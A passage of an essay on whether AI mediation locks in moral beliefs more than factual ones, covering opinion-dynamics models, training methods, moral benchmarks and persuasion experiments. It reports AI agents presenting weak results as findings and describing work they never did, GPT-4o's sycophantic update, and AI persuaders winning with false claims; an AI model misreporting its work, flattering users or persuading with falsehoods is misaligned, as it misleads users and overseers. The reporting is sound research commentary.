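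This leaves the question of why anyone punishes. Punishing takes time and makes enemies, so a villager does better by following the custom and letting the neighbours punish those who break it. If everyone does this, the custom collapses. Boyd and Richerson answer that people also punish those who don't punish, and those who don't punish *them*, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd find this coherent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick".

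They argue that when nearly everyone obeys, there are few offences to punish, so punishers lose very little. A slight tendency to copy the majority is then enough to keep people punishing. To keep people obeying without punishment, this tendency would have to outweigh people's habit of copying whoever is most successful, and a culture that conformist would never adopt anything new. With punishment, copying the majority needs only 2.5% of the total weight if people slip up one time in 20 and punishing harms the punisher half as much as it harms the person punished.

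People may also punish dissenters to prove that they themselves are sincere. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy describe a wine tasting at which some participants went along with a mistaken group judgment under social pressure, then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. The researchers argue that people who have conformed do this to make their agreement look sincere, and that it increases the pressure on everyone else.

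Punishment controls what people do and say, but not directly what they think. Private opinion can change a lot while public behaviour stays the same, so the rule can collapse suddenly. In the imaginary village, following the custom is no longer worthwhile once the number of punishers falls from 22 to 21. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a real norm that had less support than it appeared to. Most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

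Punishment can keep factual errors in place too, as Stalin's police did, but once it stops, people can still use the evidence to correct them. When a society stops punishing dissent about an untested value, people are free to change their views but have no such evidence to guide them.

### An AI system with a fixed answer

An untested belief can also stay in place without threats if everybody keeps consulting a source that never changes. In *Opinion Dynamics of Social Learning with a Conflicting Source*, Glass and Glass (2021) added such a source to Hegselmann and Krause's model, one that pulls opinions away from the truth, such as a radical group. They found that when access to the truth is restricted, adding more truth seekers does little to help people reach it.

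A simpler version suits the case of AI mediation. Suppose that an AI system always gives the answer *m* to some question, and that people give this answer a weight *w* when they form their opinions. For a uniform population, the equation becomes

*x*′ = *aT* + (1 − *a*)[(1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*]

Reality pulls opinion towards *T* while the AI system pulls it towards *m*, so opinion settles between them. Suppose the truth is 1 and the system's answer is 0, which is as wrong as possible. If *a* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.3, opinion settles near 0.15. The test still works in every round, but people end up much closer to the system's error than to the truth. The table gives the resting point for other values, which are again illustrations, not estimates.

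| Pull of reality (*a*) | AI weight 0.01 | AI weight 0.05 | AI weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows an untested value. Opinion always ends up at *m*, however little weight people give the AI system, because nothing pulls the other way. The weight affects only how long this takes. Opinion covers half the distance in about two rounds if *w* is 0.3, and in about 690 rounds if *w* is 0.001.

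The fixed answer also keeps opinion from drifting away. Without the AI system, shocks of 0.01 per round would make an untested opinion wander without limit. If the system has a weight of 0.3, opinion typically stays within about 0.014 of *m*, and even a weight of 0.01 keeps it within about 0.07. A small but constant influence can therefore hold in place a belief that would drift if it were merely untested.

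Scriptures and constitutions have long had some of the same effect. But people have to interpret a text before it can settle a new case, and their interpretations gradually change. An AI system can apply the same view to every new case, for everyone who asks.

All of this can happen whether *m* is right or wrong. If the system's answer is true, it will lead people out of an error that nothing else would have corrected, and then keep them out of it. But people who cannot test a belief cannot easily tell whether the system has corrected an error or entrenched one, and they will feel equally settled either way.

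The example also depends heavily on *m* staying the same. Developers replace their models often, and a new model may give a different answer. Opinion would then follow the new answer, and because everybody hears it at about the same time, AI mediation would add to the shared shocks that make untested beliefs drift. The system might instead repeat whatever the population already thinks. In a uniform population, *m* then equals *x*, the weight *w* cancels out, and the equation is the same as it was without AI, so the system neither moves opinion nor holds it still.

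### Learning from the people it advises

Real populations are not uniform, and an AI system may learn more from some people than from others. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a model where each person starts with one noisy signal about the truth and gets no further evidence. People then average the opinions of those they listen to. An AI system learns from a weighted mixture of everyone's opinions and gives people a summary, which they include in their averages. Eventually everyone agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far this consensus is from the plain average of the original signals, which is the best estimate people could make by pooling what they knew.

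A well-designed system can bring the consensus closer to that average, for instance by giving more weight to a minority whose signals would otherwise get lost. But its designers don't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on AI, so they need training weights that help in many circumstances. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the system updates slowly enough. If it updates too fast, there are essentially none, because the system keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced. Systems that each learn from one community or about one topic improve the consensus in all the circumstances the model considers, and replacing them with a single global system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic.

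Slow updating helps here, whereas in the previous example the danger was a system that never updated. These results are compatible because a slow system keeps repeating what people thought before they had all influenced one another, which preserves both the information and the errors in their early opinions.

Moral beliefs resemble the beliefs in this model if people start with some convictions and then can consult only one another. But the model assumes that the starting signals are independent and correct on average, so people's errors tend to cancel out. The slave owners in the imaginary society got their convictions from similar upbringings and all err in the same direction, so even a perfect summary of their beliefs would include the belief that slavery is acceptable.

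### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues use a formal model to argue that a steady supply of new evidence may not prevent this. They also look for the feedback loop in simulations and chat logs.

In their model, *N* agents estimate an unknown number. Each agent measures it once per round, with some random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements, and its confidence grows as it takes more of them. Each agent also hears what others believe and combines this with its private belief, giving more weight to whoever is more confident. It then passes on only the combined belief, so the others can't tell which part came from its own measurements.

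The trust matrix is a grid of numbers that records how seriously each agent takes each of the others. An entry of 0 means the agent ignores the other one, 0.5 means it counts the other's stated confidence at half its value, and 1 means it takes that confidence at face value. An entry can be above 1 if an agent trusts another more than itself.

Qiu and colleagues represent AI mediation by making one agent an AI system and the other *N* − 1 agents its human users, who do not talk to one another. The system multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user multiplies the system's by λ₂. Suppose one user, Ann, takes some measurements and tells the system what she thinks. The system's next answer partly reflects what she told it, but Ann doesn't realise this. She takes the answer as independent support for her view and becomes more confident. She then reports her increased confidence,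 and the system learns from that as well.

Whether confidence keeps growing depends on how much of it comes back after one pass through the loop. One unit of confidence from Ann becomes λ₁ units in the AI system. Each of the *N* − 1 users then adds λ₂ times that amount to their own confidence. After one pass, Ann's unit has produced (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units across the population.

If this product is below 1, repeated evidence fades, much as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. New measurements keep their influence, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate. At 1.1, for example, one unit of evidence grows to nearly 14,000 after 100 trips. The earliest measurements eventually outweigh everything people learn later, and belief freezes at a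 value those measurements happened to suggest.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the change comes at exactly

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

and check this by running the model 15 times at each of three settings. At 0.9, belief approached the truth in every run. At 1.0 it still headed that way, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, every run ended at a false value. The threshold is easy to cross. With 100 users and one AI system, *N* is 101, and it is enough for λ₁ and λ₂ both to be slightly above 0.1. Each side could discount what it hears from the other almost tenfold, and belief would still lock in.

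The threshold does not depend on the amount of random error in the measurements. More accurate instruments give new evidence more weight, but they add just as much weight to the old evidence already going round the loop, so the balance between them stays the same. Above the threshold, reality therefore does not protect factual beliefs, and beliefs about fertiliser lock in as surely as beliefs about justice.

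Below the threshold, facts and values differ again. If observations about a moral question are ten times as noisy as observations about crops, people need a hundred times as many to reach the same accuracy. With no observations, nothing corrects the belief, however low the product is.

Accuracy still matters above the threshold because it affects how wrong the frozen belief is. By the theorem, that belief has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but it may settle very close. A society that permanently fixes its estimate of the boiling point of water to within a hundredth of a degree loses little, but one that permanently fixes its first impressions of who deserves to be free could do great harm.

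### What would break the loop

The theorem's printed statement refers to private beliefs, but its proof is about the combined beliefs. Private beliefs are only averages of people's own measurements, so they approach the truth whatever the AI system does. After a thousand rounds in this model, every user confidently believes a wrong answer despite having a thousand measurements that point to the right one.

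Real people might notice when an AI system contradicts their own evidence. If Ann's thousand measurements average 5, and the system tells her with enormous confidence that the answer is 3, she has good reason to doubt it. People in the model never make this comparison, since their trust doesn't depend on what the system says. A farmer whose barley keeps dying when he follows an AI system's advice will probably make the comparison eventually. It is harder for someone whose private evidence is a vague discomfort at how the hill people live. Since everyone else is so sure, he may conclude that he is being sentimental.

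In an extension of the model, trust can change over time and differ between users. Lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and the combined strength of the loop always stays above the threshold by some margin. If the strength later falls below the threshold, the growth in confidence can be undone. For example, if repeated confidence grows by 10% per trip for 100 trips, and trust then falls until that confidence shrinks by 10% per trip, it returns to its original size after about another 90 trips. If everyone stopped listening to the system altogether, they would return at once to their private beliefs, which are roughly correct.

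In the model, then, trust in the AI system keeps the belief in place, rather than anything about the belief itself. A scandal that destroyed that trust would make the belief easier to change. Factual mistakes can cause such scandals, because people can see when a bridge has fallen down. A moral mistake that everyone shares with the system will not embarrass anybody. But people may well lose confidence in a system's moral advice after it makes a mistake about a bridge, so a factual failure could make values easier to change too.

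Read literally, the threshold implies that a system with a million users can cause lock-in even if each of them hardly trusts it. Qiu and colleagues warn against this reading because people tend to discount large groups. A poll of five million strangers may affect a person less than a private conversation with five friends. A system might likewise give its users a fixed total weight, *L*, regardless of their number. Then λ₁ is *L* divided by *N* − 1, and the condition for lock-in becomes *L*λ₂ > 1, which does not depend on the number of users. If the system also gave all its users together no more weight than one fully trusted person, *L* would be at most 1, and lock-in would require users to trust the system more than they trust themselves.

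The most important assumption is that nobody accounts for the loop. Belief propagation, a standard method in computer science for combining evidence across a network, avoids double counting by leaving out of each message whatever came from its recipient. If the AI system could do this for Ann, it would give her only information that came from other people, and would never return her own opinion to her as if it were somebody else's. In a network with one system at the centre and no contact between users, this would remove the double counting completely.

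Real systems can't account for this loop well, because nobody can trace which sentences on the internet people wrote after talking to a chatbot. But developers and users could account for it roughly by treating agreement between people and AI systems as weaker evidence than it seems. Qiu and colleagues think they mostly don't do this now. Developers treat people's feedback as though their models had not influenced it, and users tend to treat the models as neutral third parties.

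The model also leaves out much that might keep beliefs from locking in. Its users never talk to one another, check a claim against an outside source or come up with a new argument. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion may work against lock-in, but that how these interact with the loop is an open question.

Abilities of that kind could matter because λ₁ can differ between subjects. With 100 users again, and λ₂ at 0.3 on every question, an AI system that can learn about fertiliser from field trials might give each user's opinion of fertiliser a weight of only 0.02. If it has little besides people's opinions to learn morality from, it might give each user's moral opinions a weight of 0.2. The product 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ would then be 0.6 for fertiliser and 6 for morality. The users would trust the system equally on both subjects, but they would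 keep learning about fertiliser while their moral beliefs froze.

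## Are AI systems corrected on facts more reliably than on values?

Whether real AI systems can learn about fertiliser or morality from anything besides people's opinions depends on how developers train them, especially on what happens when a system gives a bad answer.

Training starts the same way for facts and values. A language model predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text, and a program adjusts the model to make the word the author wrote more likely. The program corrects the model only for failing to match the text, so if most authors repeat a falsehood, the model learns to repeat it too. Facts still have some advantage, because many authors tested their factual claims before writing them down, but nobody tests those claims again during training.

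Lin, Hilton and Evans measured the effect in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they were better at imitating what people write.

Later models do much better on such questions, but they can still share a factual error. In *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked current models whether Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think the welfare of AI systems matters for its own sake. Without a web search, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra both answered that Yudkowsky does not, an answer N8 Programs considers mistaken. Anyone could settle this by asking him, but training includes no such step.

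### Code that runs and proofs that check

Later in training, developers give some answers a much better test by using verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check of correctness. For example, the task might be to write a program that finds the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers.

1. The model writes eight programs.
2. A computer runs each program on lists whose medians the developer already knows.
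3. A program that gets every list right earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
4. The training software subtracts the average reward from each program's reward. If two programs pass, the average is 0.25, so those two score +0.75 and the other six score −0.25.
5. The software adjusts the model to make programs like the two successful ones more likely, and goes on to the next task.

One of the failed programs might have returned a single middle number from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. It fails even if it looks elegant and many people would have approved of it. The computer detects the error by running tests, but a person chose those tests, and a careless choice lets errors through. If every test list had an odd number of entries, the faulty program would have passed.

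Proofs allow a stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. Suppose a model has to prove that there is no largest prime number. Its proof might rely on the plausible claim that multiplying together all the numbers from 1 to *n* and adding 1 always gives a prime larger than *n*. The claim is false, because the result is 25 when *n* is 4, so Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. The correct argument is that the result must have a prime factor larger than *n*, because dividing it by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Lean accepts a proof along these lines, and the model then receives its reward.

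In November 2026 a check of this kind settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

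*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers got through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The verdicts came from the proof checkers rather than from Claude, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. His explanation of the proof for human readers was still a 265-page draft on 22 November, and it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they had a full explanation of it in ordinary prose.

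An outside check like this lets people accept a surprising result without trusting whoever produced it. Suppose Claude had instead produced 17 million lines of argument that eating meat is wrong. If somebody managed to translate the argument into Lean, the kernel could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but not that the moral premises were true, and anyone who wanted to keep eating meat could reject one of them.

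### Answers that people prefer

For questions that no program can mark, developers rely heavily on preference training, which uses judgments by people or models of which answer is better. A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

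*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly, and a lead of 1 for A predicts that 73% of them will prefer A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

The error signal is a low score, which represents the raters' disapproval. A diligent rater can look up the answer to a question about fertiliser, but has only moral opinions to consult on whether the owners may keep the hill people as slaves. If 95% of raters in the owners' society prefer the answer "yes", the reward model learns to score "yes" about 2.9 higher than "no".

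Training can make the language model more one-sided than the raters. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and β is the strength of this penalty. Training that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies the model's original odds of answering "yes" by *e*^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β). If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, it will answer "yes" 95% of the time, like the raters. If β is 0.5, the odds of "yes" are 361 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and the model almost never gives the dissenting answer.

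So preference training does correct values, and quite forcefully. A model that started to recommend theft would soon get low scores. But the correction moves the model towards the raters' opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

Developers can also train a model on a written statement of values. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two new answers fits the principles better, and these judgments replace many of the human raters' choices. Although the error signal comes from a model, the people who wrote the principles largely decide what counts as an error.

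OpenAI starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them, according to a company statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Outsiders can criticise a published document more easily than thousands of ratings. But if nobody objects to a moral mistake in the document, better training only makes the model follow the mistake more faithfully.

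### Beyond the automatic checks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

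The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but human reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Their errors survived because they failed at the last step of the test, which is acting on the criticism.

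The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. The agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), a larger study with similar results, nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

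A measurable goal does not always lead AI agents to better ideas, because a score can show that an idea has failed without showing what would work better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could run experiments and measure how much each idea improved performance, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

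The gap in these studies is between questions whose answers a program can mark and all other questions, which include most of history, many forecasts and much of science. Because the studies concern factual questions, this is not a gap between facts and values. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work that experiments and formal methods cannot easily evaluate "conceptual research", and treats philosophy as only one part of it. Values are probably the clearest case of questions that are hard to check, because many factual questions can at least be checked by slow or expensive methods.

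### Six-fingered hands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has argued for years that AI will be worse at philosophy than at science. Training requires either a lot of good data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has little of either. We also don't understand good philosophical reasoning well enough to write a program that could grade it. AI may therefore speed up technology much more than it speeds up thinking about how to use technology. Dai also fears that AI could set philosophy back by becoming better at producing plausible arguments than at finding correct ones.

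His post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI's philosophy with the hands drawn by early image generators, which often had four or six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, as good philosophy is. But anybody can count fingers, and developers could photograph more hands. Dai later noted that the hands had become much better. He sees no similarly quick way to recognise bad philosophy or to produce more good philosophy.

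In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate. In philosophy there may always be another counterargument. He compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer any number of times before settling on the right one, so nobody can know whether its current answer is final.

A reader objected that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not put them in charge, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. But people can tell that an AI mathematician is bad because its proofs fail, and Dai argues that philosophy has no equivalent. The same reader asked why bad philosophy should worry us more than bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. This reply relies on much the same contrast between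 facts and values that his argument is meant to support, since people recover from bad policies partly by noticing that they have become poorer.

Dai has also suggested, however, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thought while science often has to wait for experiments. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI could plausibly mimic whatever allows people to know philosophical truths. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to produce many philosophical arguments, but weaker reasons to expect that anyone will be able to pick out the right ones, because, as Dai points out, philosophers who have read the same arguments often disagree about which side has won. A system that mimicked the philosophers of a slave-owning society might also inherit their blind spots along with their skill.

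### Marking a moral test

Researchers test the moral judgments of AI systems, but they need a source of correct answers. ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, includes stories in which the model must say whether the narrator did something wrong. The longer stories come from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. The researchers kept only forum stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and used the majority verdict as the correct answer. This method suits their aim of testing whether a model knows what most people think, but it is a poor way to find out whether most people are right.

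Suppose researchers in the owners' society build a test in the same way. In one story, the narrator finds a man from the hills hiding in his barn, ties him up and returns him to his owner. Of 100 readers, 97 vote that the narrator did nothing wrong, so the researchers record "not wrong" as the correct answer. The test has 100 stories, ten of which involve slavery, and the readers are right about the other 90. A model that shares all the readers' views scores 100. A model that makes no moral mistakes scores 90, and a developer who chooses between them by score will pick the one that approves of slavery.

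The agreement rule makes this worse. If opponents of slavery win over a few more readers and agreement on the story falls to 94%, the researchers will drop the story from the next edition. A model therefore loses marks for opposing slavery while hardly any readers oppose it, and gains marks only once at least 95% do.

Factual tests have wrong answer keys too. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. Among the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57%. They could find these mistakes because they could check the answers against other sources. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues could build *TruthfulQA* from things that people commonly get wrong. Building a moral version would require knowing which popular moral beliefs are false, and many people would dispute the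 list.

Other tests grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, scores answers against lists of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. If a list included considering what the captured man wanted, a model could earn marks for noticing something the readers had ignored, but the experts who write the lists may ignore it too.

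### A flatterer withdrawn after three days

Some flaws in an AI system's values become apparent when people use it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. This response was much faster than the Soviet Union's rejection of Lysenko's false biology, which took more than thirty years.

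User approval had helped cause the fault. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. People tend to like an answer that praises them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's automatic tests did not detect the flattery and that a trial with some users went well. A few expert testers felt that something was wrong, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good.

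In this case, consequences did correct a fault of value. This happened partly because flattery often involves factual errors, and someone who hears that a hopeless business plan is brilliant may lose money on it. It also happened because most people already believe that an adviser should not flatter them, so users objected when the update made the model worse by their own standards.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists, as one of OpenAI's remedies, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help a little even with moral mistakes that a model shares with its users. Satisfaction is still a matter of opinion, but users give that opinion after living with the advice for a while, so it is somewhat like the result of an experiment in living.

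### Who corrects the documents?

If a model breaks a rule in its developer's published values, the developer can retrain the model, but if the rule itself is wrong, somebody has to notice and rewrite it. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec many times since publishing it in May 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's original constitution with a much longer one that explains the reasons for its guidance.

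Public opinion is one ground for revision. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some of the passages where the two differed. This process can correct a company whose values are unusual, but in the owners' society it would have removed any passage that criticised slavery.

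Developers also respond to harm. In October 2025, after months of reports that chatbots had encouraged some users' delusions, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania, and on supporting users' relationships with other people. This kind of correction resembles Railton's account of how societies learn from unrest, and it has the same weakness. It works best for people who can make trouble for the company, such as users, who can complain to journalists, cancel their subscriptions or sue. People who never use the system but are harmed by the advice it gives others may not know it was involved.

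The other main basis for correcting values is the developers' own reflection. Anthropic says in its 2026 constitution that parts of the document will probably look misguided later, perhaps even deeply wrong, and that it intends to revise them as its understanding improves. It also asked Claude models for comments, although their training had already taught them much of what Anthropic believes. This kind of reflection has no outside check, but it can reveal mistakes that surveys and complaints would miss. For example, the constitution asks Claude to give weight to the welfare of non-human beings, including animals, which can't complain to a developer.

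## Do AI assistants shift values more than factual beliefs?

The values that developers train into a model will spread through a society only if the model's users adopt them. Experiments show that AI systems can change people's moral views, sometimes for weeks. AI systems also change factual beliefs, and no experiment has yet shown that values change more or for longer. Nearly every study measures only one of the two kinds of belief.

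### Advice about runaway trolleys

Experiments on moral advice often use two dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes recommended sacrificing the one person and sometimes opposed it. They showed 767 Americans one of these answers each, then asked for their own judgment. People leaned towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and 80% said it had not influenced them.

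The arguments in the AI's answers may have mattered little. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice swayed people even without a justification, and suggests that people welcome a way out of a dilemma. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a dilemma after a language model argued against it.

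*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last. The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, and the other from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

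In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act does a lot of good, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does little good, and both theories reject it. Let *A* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects where the theories conflict, and *B* the share they reject where the theories agree. The person's utilitarian score *U* and deontological score *D* are then

*U* = *B* − *A*

*D* = *A* / (1 − *U*)

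Someone who rejects five of the ten acts that do a lot of good, and nine of the ten that do little, has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. Because the scores are separate, a chatbot can raise one without lowering the other. In this experiment, each chatbot raised only the score for its own theory.

Psychologists often report such effects as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. But people judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their verdicts without adopting a principle.

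A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly addresses this. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies by raising people's deontological scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on any of them.

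In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of more ordinary wrongs, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. On average, the high ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and neither had moved back two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

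When people rate something twice, extreme first ratings tend to move towards the middle, which would look much like persuasion here. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, but their sample is small, and only 26 people had any low ratings to raise. Neither they nor Lyu and colleagues asked factual questions, so neither study can show whether values are unusually easy to shift.

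### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the best-known experiment on factual beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that such conversations work equally well when people think they are talking to a human expert.

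*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting evidence. Moral advice can work without reasons, but this may not mean that values are easier to change than factual beliefs. The conspiracy believers already had a definite opinion, while few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save others.

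People also accept unexplained advice on factual questions when they are unsure. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, a question with a right answer. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 33% of the time. So how settled a belief is may matter more than whether it is factual or moral.

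*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing shifts in values and factual beliefs. 500 Americans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy while it played a typical supporter of the opposing party. Afterwards, they estimated more accurately what that party's supporters believe (*d* = 0.46) and felt warmer towards those supporters (*d* = 0.37). The factual beliefs moved slightly more, but warmth is a feeling rather than a belief about right and wrong, and it may have risen because of the factual correction. Democrats, who started with larger misconceptions, gained more than Republicans on both measures.

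### Persuasion about policies

Most opinions about policy are mixed beliefs, because people hold them partly for factual reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policies. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved people's agreement about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the elite debaters moved it about 8.

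The AI systems seem to have won by saying more, making about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

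So AI systems changed opinions about policy with factual claims that their listeners could not judge. A fourteen-minute chat is too short for anyone to act on a false belief and see the consequences. Even if factual errors are eventually corrected and moral errors aren't, an experiment that measures beliefs right after a conversation cannot detect the difference.

AI systems can also influence opinions without arguing. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found similar shifts among 2,582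 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

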